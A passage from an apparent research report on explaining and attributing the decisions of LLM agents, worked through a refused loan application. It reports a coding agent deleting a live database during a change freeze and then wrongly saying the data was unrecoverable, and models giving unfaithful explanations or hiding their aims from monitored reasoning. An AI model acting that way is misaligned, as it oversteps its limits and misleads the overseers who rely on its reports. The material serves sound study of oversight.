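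Between 5 and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the altered case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, saying it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Scores were lowest on moral dilemmas like this one, at 6%, and highest on diabetes cases, at 43%. On the income questions, which are closest to a loan decision, explanations were more likely to mislead when the altered case changed the person's education or occupation. Changes in sex, race or age made no clear difference.

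Other recent studies also have mixed results. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit an input so that their own decision would change. Larger models did this more reliably, but when the prompt guided the models with a rationale, their edits became more like human ones and less faithful. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) covers the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. The models' explanations were fluent but only weakly faithful. Methods that probe a model from outside were more reliable but took much more computing time.

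Mayne and colleagues tested whether models have information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The Gemma 3 models showed this advantage even though they write no separate reasoning before they answer, so it can't come entirely from rereading such text. This is evidence of some introspection, contrary to what Herrewijnen and colleagues would expect. But the advantage is small. For GPT-5 models, self-explanations scored 35.9% and the substitutes 31.7%, so an outsider's explanation provided nearly nine-tenths of the benefit.

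Researchers can sometimes check a model's explanation of its own answer against its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Lindsey and colleagues of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the model worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, while other parts calculated the sum. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying. The answer was correct, but the explanation left out the lookup table.

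In another case, Lindsey's team gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation ending in 4, but its activations showed that it had started from the hint and worked backwards to an intermediate value that fitted. The same approach might one day show whether a date or a position in a list led the retrieval agent to payslip A. Barez and colleagues note that the detailed methods currently scale poorly and that the less computationally demanding ones give only coarse or correlational results.

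An agent's account of its actions can be wrong in ordinary use, as a well-known incident shows. Fortune reported in July 2025 that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a freeze on changes. The agent told him that it had panicked and that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin disproved the claim about recovery by recovering the data, but he had no way to check the claim about panic, which is the one that sounds like an explanation. That claim is plausible mainly because a person in that position might well have panicked.

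### Accounts written by a second model

A company may prefer to have a separate model explain what its agent is doing. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested this in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, using a simulated agent that tracked electricity demand in Germany and adjusted generation. The agent was a statistical program, so the researchers could read its estimate of demand directly. At each hourly step, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or a Gemini model received that estimate, the latest reading, the forecast and the agent's action, and wrote one sentence explaining the action.

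For ten steps, the researchers added 600 megawatts to every demand reading. The agent's estimate drifted by up to 490 megawatts, about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. None of the 30 explanations mentioned a problem. At the end of the period, GPT-4o described the agent's action as "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick".

This result is less damning than it sounds, because the explainers had little chance of noticing the drift. The agent's estimates were normally off by about 400 megawatts, and each explainer saw only one step at a time. Raval and colleagues tried only one size of error and didn't check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught the drift. The result does show that an explainer can faithfully describe reasoning that starts from a false figure. A model that saw only the decision agent's trajectory would do the same with the 1,900 euros.

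The researchers also picked steps where the agent's action went in the opposite direction to the next change in demand, although its own planner had rated an action in the other direction as better. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of 20 cases, and Gemini in 19 of 20. Their explanations cited correct figures but typically described the action as cautious or as smoothing out demand.

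With 20 cases per model, these rates are too imprecise to rank the three. The models are also old, and the cases came from about eight days of data, with no record of exactly how the researchers selected them. In the prompt, the researchers asked why the agent had chosen the action and told the explainer to focus on practical implications, "not the math". This wording comes close to asking for a justification. Raval and colleagues argue that companies do write prompts like this. They suggest asking instead whether the state of the grid justified the action, but they haven't tested whether that helps. They also found that text from outside sources can influence what an explainer writes.

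### Is stated reasoning an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought shouldn't count as an explanation unless someone has verified it. They require an explanation to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they led to the decision, though it need not include every calculation. Hint tests show that models can leave such factors out. Other experiments show that models can silently correct their own mistakes, for example by calculating the long side of a triangle as 16 and then using the correct value of 13 a few lines later. Since a language model does many computations in parallel, a single line of reasoning may describe only one of several routes to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a finding by Boppana and colleagues that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

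Many researchers rely on a model's chain of thought anyway. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that in 21.7% of them, the method or safety argument depended on the text being faithful.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. Any short description of a huge computation has to leave things out. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Giving models more computation raised the rate at which they mentioned hints to as much as 90% in some settings. These are good reasons not to treat every omission as a deception. But if the order of the results determined the retrieval agent's choice, its explanation is still unfaithful, because "payslip A is the most recent"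 gives a wrong reason as well as leaving out the right one.

Another reply is that people also make up reasons after the fact, and we accept their explanations. Barez and colleagues answer that in important matters we check what people say against documents and other evidence, but users often don't check a model's chain of thought this way. They add that training can teach a model to keep its real aims out of its reasoning, and that we are free to inspect a model's activations in ways we could never inspect a person's thoughts.

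The strongest evidence for trusting a model's account comes from tasks that it can't do without writing out its reasoning. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models maths problems that were too hard for them, together with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, and others required several steps of working, such as solving a puzzle in an email and adding 4. Among 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without reasoning in writing, the researchers found only three in which it plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

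METR's standard was looser than that of Barez and colleagues. A model that worked through the clue's arithmetic but claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream would pass. The looser standard is reasonable for METR's purpose, which was to find out whether a reader could tell what the model was doing. A second model, reading only the problem, the reasoning and the answer, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on clues that needed no working. However, METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably.

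The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. METR warns against taking a chain of thought at face value, and Barez and colleagues support using it to monitor models. A monitor can look for signs of one kind of behaviour and tolerate gaps elsewhere, but an applicant who asks why she was refused needs the actual cause. Whether an account can be trusted also depends on the task. Choosing between two payslips probably requires no written reasoning, so METR's result about difficult clues is little evidence that the retrieval agent's line is accurate. The result would apply better to a fraud check that compared a year of bank statements.

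The number of tasks that require written reasoning is also shrinking. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI also reported that the model can complete many more tasks without any chain of thought. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Davies and Bearman propose five measures that developers should publish, including how faithful and how readable the reasoning is. Each of the three companies has published only some of these, so a lender choosing a model for its agents can't yet compare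 the companies' models on monitorability.

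## How can one establish which step caused an outcome?

The most direct way to find out whether a step mattered is to change it, let the run continue, and compare the outcomes. The lender's developer could return the system to the point where the retrieval agent had found both payslips, make it reply "3,200 euros", and let the other components run. If the tool then returned 630 and the decision agent approved the loan, the choice of payslip changed the outcome.

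A replay is a new run of a recorded trajectory, either unchanged or with one step altered. A single replay is convincing only if everything after the altered step is predictable. A model's choices can vary from run to run, so a developer who alters the agent's greeting and then sees an approval learns very little from that one replay. The developer needs many replays and also has to decide how much the later steps may vary. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) compares three options, which can give very different results for the same step.

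### Three ways to measure an effect

All three begin by redrawing step k, which means having the agent choose again in the same situation. The new action, a′k, may be the same as the old one. In the formulas, y is the outcome of the original run, Y is the outcome of a replay, and E is an average over many replays. do(ak := a′k) means that the developer sets step k to the new action and leaves everything before it unchanged.

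For the total effect with fresh randomness, every later step decides anew:

TE_fresh(k) = E[Y | do(ak := a′k), new random draws after k] − y

The measure is the average outcome after redrawing the step and letting the rest of the run play out freely, minus the actual outcome.

For the total effect with the original randomness, the later steps reuse the random numbers with which the model first picked its words. If a later step gets the same numbers as before, it can act differently only because the altered step gave it something different to read:

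TE_same(k) = E[Y | do(ak := a′k), original random draws after k] − y

For the direct effect, the developer makes every later step repeat its original action, whatever it would otherwise have done:

DE(k) = E[Y | do(ak := a′k), original actions after k] − y

TE_same minus DE is the mediated effect, the part of the step's influence that came from changing later decisions.

### The loan as a four-step chain

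Mahale works through an artificial chain of four steps, each with two options, 0 and 1. Applied to the loan, the steps could be these:

- Step 0: the decision agent picks one of two greetings.
- Step 1: the retrieval agent picks the current payslip (0) or the outdated one (1).
- Step 2: the decision agent picks one of two layouts for an internal note.
- Step 3: the decision agent approves the loan (0) or refuses it (1).

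The first three choices are coin tosses, and the greeting and the layout affect nothing. The last step follows the payslip with probability 0.9, which Mahale calls the fidelity, and does the opposite otherwise. The decision agent is therefore less predictable here than in the original example. The outcome is

y = w·a1 + (1 − w)·a3

with the weight w set to 0.5. One can think of y as harm to the applicant, with half a point for an outdated income on her file and half a point for the refusal.

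In the original run, the retrieval agent picked the outdated payslip and the decision agent refused, so y = 1. The random number at the last step was 0.77, and the decision agent follows the payslip whenever that number is below 0.9. A negative value in the table means redrawing the step reduces the harm on average.

| Step | TE_fresh | TE_same | DE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0. Greeting | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
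| 1. Payslip | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2. Layout | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Refusal | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

A redrawn payslip is equally likely to be outdated or current. With the original randomness, the decision agent still has 0.77 and follows whichever payslip it gets. The harm is 1 or 0, which averages 0.5, so the effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.50. With fresh randomness, the decision agent sometimes goes against the payslip, but approvals and refusals are still equally likely overall, so the effect is again −0.50. If the developer holds the refusal fixed, the harm is 1 with the outdated payslip and 0.5 with the current one. The average is 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25.

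The greeting can't affect anything. But when the developer redraws it and reruns every later step with new randomness, the retrieval agent also makes a new choice of payslip. The harm then averages 0.5, as it would in any new run, so the greeting gets the same score as the payslip, −0.50. More replays don't help, because Mahale proves that the two values are equal on every run of this chain. If the developer reuses the original randomness instead, the retrieval agent picks the same payslip as before and the greeting scores zero.

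The direct effect also has a weakness, because calculating it requires the developer to imagine the lender refusing an applicant whose current payslip it has just read, which the decision agent would do only one time in ten. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how plausible the pinned actions are.

### When a step that mattered scores zero

In about one run in ten, the random number at the last step is 0.9 or higher. Suppose the retrieval agent picks the outdated payslip in such a run and the decision agent approves the loan anyway. The harm is 0.5 because the income on file is wrong. If the redraw produces the current payslip, the decision agent again does the opposite of what the payslip suggests and refuses the loan. The file is now correct but the applicant has no loan, so the harm is still 0.5. TE_same is zero, although the payslip changed both the file and the decision. TE_fresh is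 also zero in this run, while the direct effect is −0.25.

The cancellation is exact only when the two parts of the harm have equal weight. When w is 0.4, TE_same for the same run is +0.10, because the outdated payslip happened to prevent the applicant from being refused.

The measured effect is also zero whenever an agent would make the same choice every time. If the retrieval agent always takes the first document, every redraw produces payslip A, and all three effects are zero even though that choice led to the refusal. This is probably the more common problem, since developers often configure agents to be as predictable as possible. Mahale recommends checking how often a redraw changes the action. If it never does, the developer has to force the other choice.

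One cannot always say what share of an effect passed through later steps, because the direct and mediated effects can oppose each other. A retrieved document might support an approval directly but also cause a later check to raise a flag. In Mahale's example of opposing influences, the total effect is 0.30, the direct effect −0.10 and the mediated effect 0.40, so the mediated "share" would be 133%.

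### Shah's rule

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) deals with the greeting problem differently. Shah's software can redraw a step, force an action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or swap the model. To find a cause, it redraws each step in turn, along with all the steps after it, as in TE_fresh. Shah noticed that an irrelevant early step then shows an effect, because the important later decision is redrawn too. Shah therefore takes the cause to be the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which is the last point at which a new decision could have changed the outcome.

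Mahale compared Shah's rule with picking the step that has the largest TE_same, using 60 random runs of the chain. Shah's rule picked the last step, the refusal, in all 60. The payslip had the largest TE_same in 52. The other eight are presumably runs in which the decision agent went against the payslip, since the payslip's TE_same is then zero.

Mahale thinks the two methods answer different questions, so neither is wrong. Shah's rule finds where the outcome became final, which would interest an employee who wants to know when someone could still have stopped the refusal. The largest TE_same shows whose choice accounts for the difference, which a developer needs to know to fix the system.

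The disagreement arises only because the decision agent is slightly unpredictable. If it always followed the payslip, redrawing the refusal would change nothing, and Shah's rule would pick the payslip too. The answer can also depend on the number of replays. The refusal's effect is only −0.05, and a developer who replays that step ten times has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no change.

Altering one step at a time gives misleading results when two steps cause a failure together. Suppose the lender refuses only if the retrieval agent picks the outdated payslip and the decision agent also fails to check its date, and each error happens 30% of the time. If the developer reruns one step and keeps the other error in place, the refusal disappears 70% of the time. This is true of either step, so when the two effects are added, the steps seem to account for 140% of the refusal.

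Shah uses Shapley values here, averaging each step's contribution when the other error stays and when the other step is redrawn too. Each step then gets (0.70 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.455. On an artificial chain with the same total of 0.91, Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45. This method has the agent make the choice again rather than removing a step, so Zhu and colleagues' objection that a pipeline with missing parts does nothing useful has less force against it.

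### What makes replay hard

On a real system, the first obstacle is that a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, even when the developer turns off random sampling. Willison (2025) reported that researchers at Thinking Machines Lab traced most of this variation to server load. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch slightly changes how the arithmetic rounds, which can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Mahale cites the researchers' test of 1,000 answers to one prompt, which produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. With software that removes the effect of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

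*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) offers a more optimistic view, citing a finding that more than 98% of tokens match when the sampling settings are fixed. In its own test, agents that wrote code produced identical output each time, while prose varied in its wording. But a 98% match may not be enough for attribution, since "payslip A" and "payslip B" differ by only one letter.

Reusing random numbers gets harder once the altered run has diverged from the original. The model's input is different, so its probabilities change and the same random number may select a different word. Mahale calculated how often two versions of a run would still pick the same word when their probabilities differ by 18%. The best possible method gives 82%, while reusing the same random number gave between 0.4% and 63% and did very badly with a vocabulary of realistic size. Even at 82% per word, only about one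 ten-word sentence in seven would be identical. Mahale tested this on made-up probabilities and has not tried it with a language model.

Runs of web-browsing agents diverge especially fast. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed an agent's chosen action and let it pick another. By the next step, the agent chose the same page element in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time, and the two pages shared about half their words. Holding a later click fixed makes little sense if the button is no longer on the page.

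The tools may also respond differently during a replay. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Wikipedia's server answered normally the first time but rejected the request during the replay because it had received too many. A developer can supply the recorded answers instead, but *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that this fails when the agent makes a request that isn't in the record.

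Replaying the loan application can repeat actions that can't be undone, such as sending the applicant a second refusal letter. Shah therefore used only simulated tools. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) answer some calls from the record and run the others live with new code, so a developer could test a new retrieval agent without sending any letters. Their tests caught the faulty code in all six recorded failures they tried, though with simulated model calls.

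A replay can also differ from the original run without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another but differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence, and restoring it removed every difference. A developer therefore has to compare an unaltered replay with the original run, not just with other replays. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no report of this comparison for any earlier method.

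### Replays of agents at work

Luan and colleagues replayed 536 failures by teams of agents doing web tasks. The same failure recurred 68% of the time when they reran the whole task, and 81% of the time when they supplied the recorded results up to the failing step and ran only the rest live.

Success on a second try is weak evidence that a developer has found the cause, because a rerun can succeed without any fix. In one task, agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The original run failed because the web pages yielded no data. A rerun with no changes produced the accepted answer, 30%, although the output stated that it was based on general historical patterns. Luan and colleagues also reran 54 originally successful tasks three times each, and 39 failed at least once.

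In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) correct for recoveries that happen by luck. They had 13 models each propose one replacement action for each of 62 failed runs by agents in a simulated online shop. For each proposal, they restored the state before the chosen step, inserted the new action, and let the agent continue five times. They repeated this with the agent's original action as a placebo and subtracted its success rate. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the placebo. Replaying the original action at a random step succeeded 28% of the time, so a test without a placebo could credit replacement actions with many recoveries that were due to luck.

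A placebo would also solve the greeting problem in Mahale's chain. The harm averages 0.5 whether the developer changes the greeting or replays the old one, so the difference is zero. Switching to the current payslip gives an average harm of 0.05, compared with 0.95 for replaying the outdated one. Neither comparison requires the original random numbers. However, the payslip comparison shows what the choice of payslip usually leads to, which may differ from what it led to in an unusual run.

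A successful correction doesn't always identify the original mistake. In one of Canale and Soulis's runs, the agent sent an incomplete email about compensation at step 43. When nine models each rewrote the email, the agent succeeded in four or five out of five attempts, compared with one for the placebo. Two other models made the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised its successes from none to three. The lender could likewise prevent the refusal by having the decision agent ask for a newer payslip, although the error began with the retrieval agent. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a yes-or-no version of this idea, in which a step is responsible if any of several proposed corrections makes the run succeed. Trying more corrections will therefore make more steps qualify.

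The most discouraging result comes from *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026). They studied agents searching software projects for the files relevant to a reported problem, and ran 1,901 continuations from 190 points in 38 tasks. They estimated the expected outcome before and after a stretch of the run and attributed the change to that stretch. None of the 190 effects was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, 5.3% were significant, about what chance would produce.

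Individual steps may still matter. He and colleagues ran eight continuations from each point, so a simple success rate would have to change by roughly 50 percentage points between two points to stand out from chance. The payslip would easily cause a change that large, but most steps in a long search probably wouldn't.

Having a language model read the whole run takes fewer resources, but He et al. found that the model's judgment depends on how much of the run it sees. When the model could see the steps after the one it was judging, it placed the blame later in 59 of 70 runs, by more than half the length of the run on average.

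Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for the first action after which the agent could no longer reach the correct result. They found one in only 66 of 596 failed customer-service runs. In the rest, the agent stopped while it could still have completed the task. By this strict standard, the choice of payslip wouldn't be decisive either, because the decision agent could still have asked for the newer one.

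### The records that attribution needs

Mahale lists twelve things that a company would have to record or arrange so that someone could trace causes later.

| Requirement | For the loan |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The order of the steps, and whose output each one used | The scoring call used the retrieval agent's reply |
| 2. The type of each step | Retrieval, tool call or model call |
| 3. All inputs and outputs, or hashes with the originals kept elsewhere | The text of both payslips |
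| 4. A fixed rule for the outcome that doesn't call a model | Refusal counts as 1, approval as 0 |
| 5. The key that generated each random draw, independent of what the agent was reading | The draw behind "payslip A" |
| 6. The model's probabilities at each draw | How likely payslip B was |
| 7. The exact model, software and hardware, and whether batch size affects the results | The setup that served the retrieval agent that day |
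| 8. Whether it is safe to repeat each tool's actions | Scoring is safe to repeat, sending a letter isn't |
| 9. The outside data each tool read, and when | The contents of the applicant's file at 10:04 |
| 10. Storage for as long as the system's technical documentation | The log survives until a late complaint |
| 11. One party responsible for the whole record, or a shared identifier | The lender and any outside scoring firm can match their logs |
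| 12. Effects with their plus or minus signs, and how often a derived figure was undefined | A "133%" share doesn't go unexplained |

The first four items let someone reconstruct the run, which Mahale thinks most monitoring tools already allow. Items 5 to 9 let them replay the run with one step changed, and the last three help the results withstand a challenge. Item 5 requires no extra resources if developers plan for it, but they can't add it afterwards. Item 6 requires the most resources, and attribution is still possible without it but less precise.

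A lender that rents its model from another company may be unable to get items 5 to 7. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may be unavailable for such models, as it was on the one service they tried. The lender could still estimate an average effect by running many replays with a placebo.

Mahale's values for the effects come from artificial chains, and no company has tried to meet the full list. Mahale also planned to test whether the steps that monitoring tools highlight, such as the slowest or wordiest, are the ones that cause decisions. The plan is public, but the test has not taken place because it required a live system making regulated decisions, which Mahale didn't have.

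## Do traces and explanations help developers find faults?

Suppose the applicant complains a week after the refusal and encloses her current payslip. No component reported an error, so the lender's developer starts from the refusal, the only visible error, and works backwards. The cutoff is correct, and the score is correct for the income that the decision agent received. The developer then finds a choice between two payslips one step further back, in another agent's part of the trace.

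With six log entries, this search takes a few minutes, but real runs can be far longer. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finding the root cause of an agent's failure, the median run length ranges from 51 to 257.5 steps across its sources, and the median distance from the root cause to the end of the run ranges from 24 to 186 steps. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can continue after a failure without raising an error, unlike a traditional program, which raises one at the point of failure.

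### Asking a program "why?"

The Whyline, a debugger that Ko and Myers introduced in 2004, let programmers ask why a program did or didn't do something, and showed them the events responsible. In user tests, it cut debugging time by a factor of nearly eight. Other researchers later applied the idea to BDI agents, whose programs consist of explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2023) describes debuggers that export a trace of such an agent's run and let the programmer ask why a given event happened.

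Yan and colleagues also built a prototype that turns one log into accounts for different readers. The account for developers follows the programming language closely and lists each goal the agent created and each plan it selected. The account for designers is in the first person and gives, for example, the intention behind an action. The researchers propose a third account for users, in the vocabulary of the field where the agent works.

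If the retrieval agent were a BDI agent, it might have a plan called "use the first document that matches". The log would show that the agent had selected this plan, and the developer could rewrite the plan. Agents built on language models have neither such plans nor printed rules like MYCIN's, so researchers have tried using a second model to read the trace and look for faults.

### Checking runs against a list of faults

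Chaduvula and colleagues at the Vector Institute gave GPT-5 each run's actions, tool calls and observations, but did not tell it whether the run had succeeded. GPT-5 judged whether the agent acted in line with the user's goal, kept to a coherent plan, chose suitable tools and called them correctly, kept track of the state of the task, and detected and recovered from errors.

On the airline tasks, losing track of the state was the fault most closely tied to failure. Runs with this fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. The researchers describe a slow failure in which the agent's picture of the task grows less accurate until the agent makes a tool call that can't be undone. The refused loan is a little like this, since the decision agent works with an income that the applicant no longer has.

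The published rates correspond to 6 successes in 16 runs with the fault and 25 in 34 runs without it. With counts this small, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time for any one fault. The researchers looked at six faults, so the chance of finding at least one such difference was higher.

In the study's second test, an agent built on GPT-4.1 attempted 33 web tasks from the AssistantBench benchmark. GPT-5 found a poor choice of tool in 48% of the failed runs and in none of the successful ones. The researchers treat this as a fault that is enough to make a run fail, but only two runs succeeded, and a harmless fault that appeared in half of all runs would be absent from both by chance a quarter of the time.

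SHAP could find only overall correlates of failure in these data, because the six marks it used leave out the order of the steps and the content of the tool calls. If agents tend to lose track on hard tasks that they would fail anyway, the mark for losing track will get a high value even if losing track caused none of the failures.

Chaduvula and colleagues argue that the marks themselves do better, because each one points to a fault in a particular run. But many of these faults were harmless. GPT-5 found poor recovery from errors in 68% of failed airline runs and 68% of successful ones. A developer who followed up every such mark would open 34 traces, 21 of them from successful runs. One model did all the judging, and the researchers leave human checks to future work.

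### Sorting failures into types

A taxonomy of failures gives developers a shared list of faults to look for and count. The best known for teams of agents is MAST, from Cemri and colleagues (2025). Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that it has 14 types of failure, derived from 150 traces, and that failures to verify results were common even in successful runs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* reports that MAST now covers more than 1,600 traces, in which poor coordination and poor system design did as much harm as mistakes by individual models. Changes to system design brought gains of 9.4% and 15.6%, so developers can benefit from knowing the common types of failure without finding the cause of any particular one.

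Counting failure types can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that someone who labels a failure by reading the finished transcript can't tell its cause from something that merely accompanied it. In their example, from a benchmark of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks reached the agent through service responses. But the benchmark used that route in 84.6% of the tasks they could classify, so the figure mostly reflects the benchmark's design rather than a particular weakness in the agents.

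*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) offers a more detailed taxonomy, with over 20 types of error grouped under reasoning, system execution, and planning and coordination. It can be hard to apply, as the loan example shows. If the retrieval agent took the first payslip in the list, the error is probably "poor information retrieval", but if it misread a date, the error is "tool output misinterpretation". The log is consistent with both, so the developer needs to know why the agent chose payslip A before choosing a label.

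*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to derive a taxonomy of failures from their own traces. It draws on a guide by Gergely Orosz and Hamel Husain, who recommend reading at least 100 traces, noting the first thing that went wrong in each, and grouping the notes into five to ten themes. The lender might end up with a category for outdated documents, which would be more useful to it than any of MAST's 14 categories.

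### Can a model find the decisive step?

Failure attribution means naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the main benchmark for it, Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 teams of agents. An algorithm assembled most of the teams. People designed one, Magentic-One, whose runs are much longer.

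Zhang and colleagues define the decisive step as

t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ with step t corrected) = 0

where Z is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. In the loan example, the lender could have avoided the refusal if the decision agent had asked for a newer payslip. But the retrieval agent could have avoided it earlier, so its choice of payslip is the decisive step. Shah's rule would take the latest such point rather than the earliest.

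Three experts spent 84 hours applying this definition to the logs, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels before discussing them. When GPT-4o did the same task, the best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time. On the longest runs, step accuracy fell almost to zero.

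Those scores are now out of date. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to work out which steps used information from which other steps. The model traces the failure backwards through these links, then goes forwards to note where an error entered, spread or was corrected. It also looks for loops in which the agents repeat themselves. This yields up to four candidate steps, and the model judges which correction would have made the run succeed, without rerunning anything.

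*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) feeds a failed run through a 27-billion-parameter model, records the model's activations at each step, and scores the steps with a small network trained on 1,496 failed runs and 1,044 successful ones.

The table gives the percentage of failures in which each method named exactly the step that the experts had chosen.

| Method | Teams assembled by an algorithm | Team designed by people |
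| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o reading one step at a time (2025) | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna reading one step at a time (2026) | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| Links between steps, from Liao and colleagues | 50.0 | 32.8 |
| Activations, from Jin and colleagues | 45.4 | 33.3 |

The best methods are therefore wrong about the step in at least half of the failures. On the team that people designed, the two best scores differ by less than one failure out of 58. Naming the agent is easier, and Liao and colleagues' method named the right one in 74% of that team's failures. All these models predate GPT-6 Astra, and a stronger model may do better, but a newer one won't necessarily. Liao and colleagues got their best results with GPT-4o, ahead of three more recent open-weight models.

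Scores also depend heavily on how a benchmark gets its failures. Who&When Pro (2026) planted a single error in each run. GPT-5.6 Luna found it 64% of the time, twice its best score in the table, and Jin and colleagues' method reached 91% after training on similar runs. A planted error is probably easier to recognise than one the agent made itself, such as taking the wrong payslip from a list of two, which looks like ordinary work.

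TRAIL tests whether a model can report both the location and the type of each error in an agent's trace. Deshpande and colleagues' annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces from web research and coding. In 2025, the best model scored 11%. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reports 61.6% on the research traces and 63.8% on the coding traces. Its method uses GPT-5.4 to judge each step separately and adds some measures of the whole run. When GPT-5.4 read each trace in one go, it scored 14.6% on the research traces and 1.4% on the coding traces.

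The improvement is impressive, but the score is the share of reported errors that match an annotation, so errors the method missed don't lower it. Another caveat is that Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells such tools. They also found faults in the annotations. In one run, a model kept calling a page-scrolling tool with invalid arguments, and the annotators blamed this mistake on the tool in two steps and on the model in the next two.

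### Which step deserves the blame?

Some of the remaining error may arise because more than one agent can reasonably be blamed for a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 220 failures using a different rule for assigning blame. If a later agent is responsible for checking for a mistake and misses it, they blame the later agent, because the run could still have recovered. For example, if the lender's instructions tell the decision agent to check the date of every payslip, the retrieval agent would be at fault under Who&When's rule, but the decision agent would be at fault under Chen and colleagues' rule. Both answers are useful to the developer, who could fix either agent and might well fix both.

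*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have more than one correct cause. Its benchmark accepts several points of view, and its researchers query a model several times instead of once. Models do well in this setup. The researchers also report that the models' reasons agree with those of human experts, although another model made the comparison. A developer with several plausible causes still has to find out which of them affected the outcome.

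Naagarajan and Streif show that a high score for locating faults can mean very little. On their customer-service runs, a rule that always names the last step is right 67 to 96% of the time without reading anything. In most of those failures the agent gave up, and by convention the step where it gave up is labeled as the fault. When they kept only failures with a decisive step that a replay could confirm, the rule did little better than chance. They want researchers to report how far a method beats the best such rule. Several published methods still clearly beat it on other benchmarks.

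Developers also need to know which runs failed before they can attribute the failures. Naagarajan and Streif used a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to judge this, and it labelled 99% of the runs as failures. When they ranked the runs by the probability behind each verdict, a failed run came ahead of a successful one only 43% of the time, which is no better than chance. Ranking by the number of steps raised this to 72%. The best single signal, at 79%, was the distance between the agent's activations and those in known successful runs. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using this distance to decide which runs a person reads first.

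Inaccurate attribution can still help a developer when the results are combined over many runs. In Zhang and colleagues' original tests, each method was usually wrong about which step caused a failure, yet all three agreed with the experts about which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures. The lender could use the same approach to learn that its retrieval agent needs work, but shouldn't rely on it to explain a single refusal to an applicant. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* likewise advises companies to keep people involved in attribution.

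### Do explanations add anything to a good trace and a rerun?

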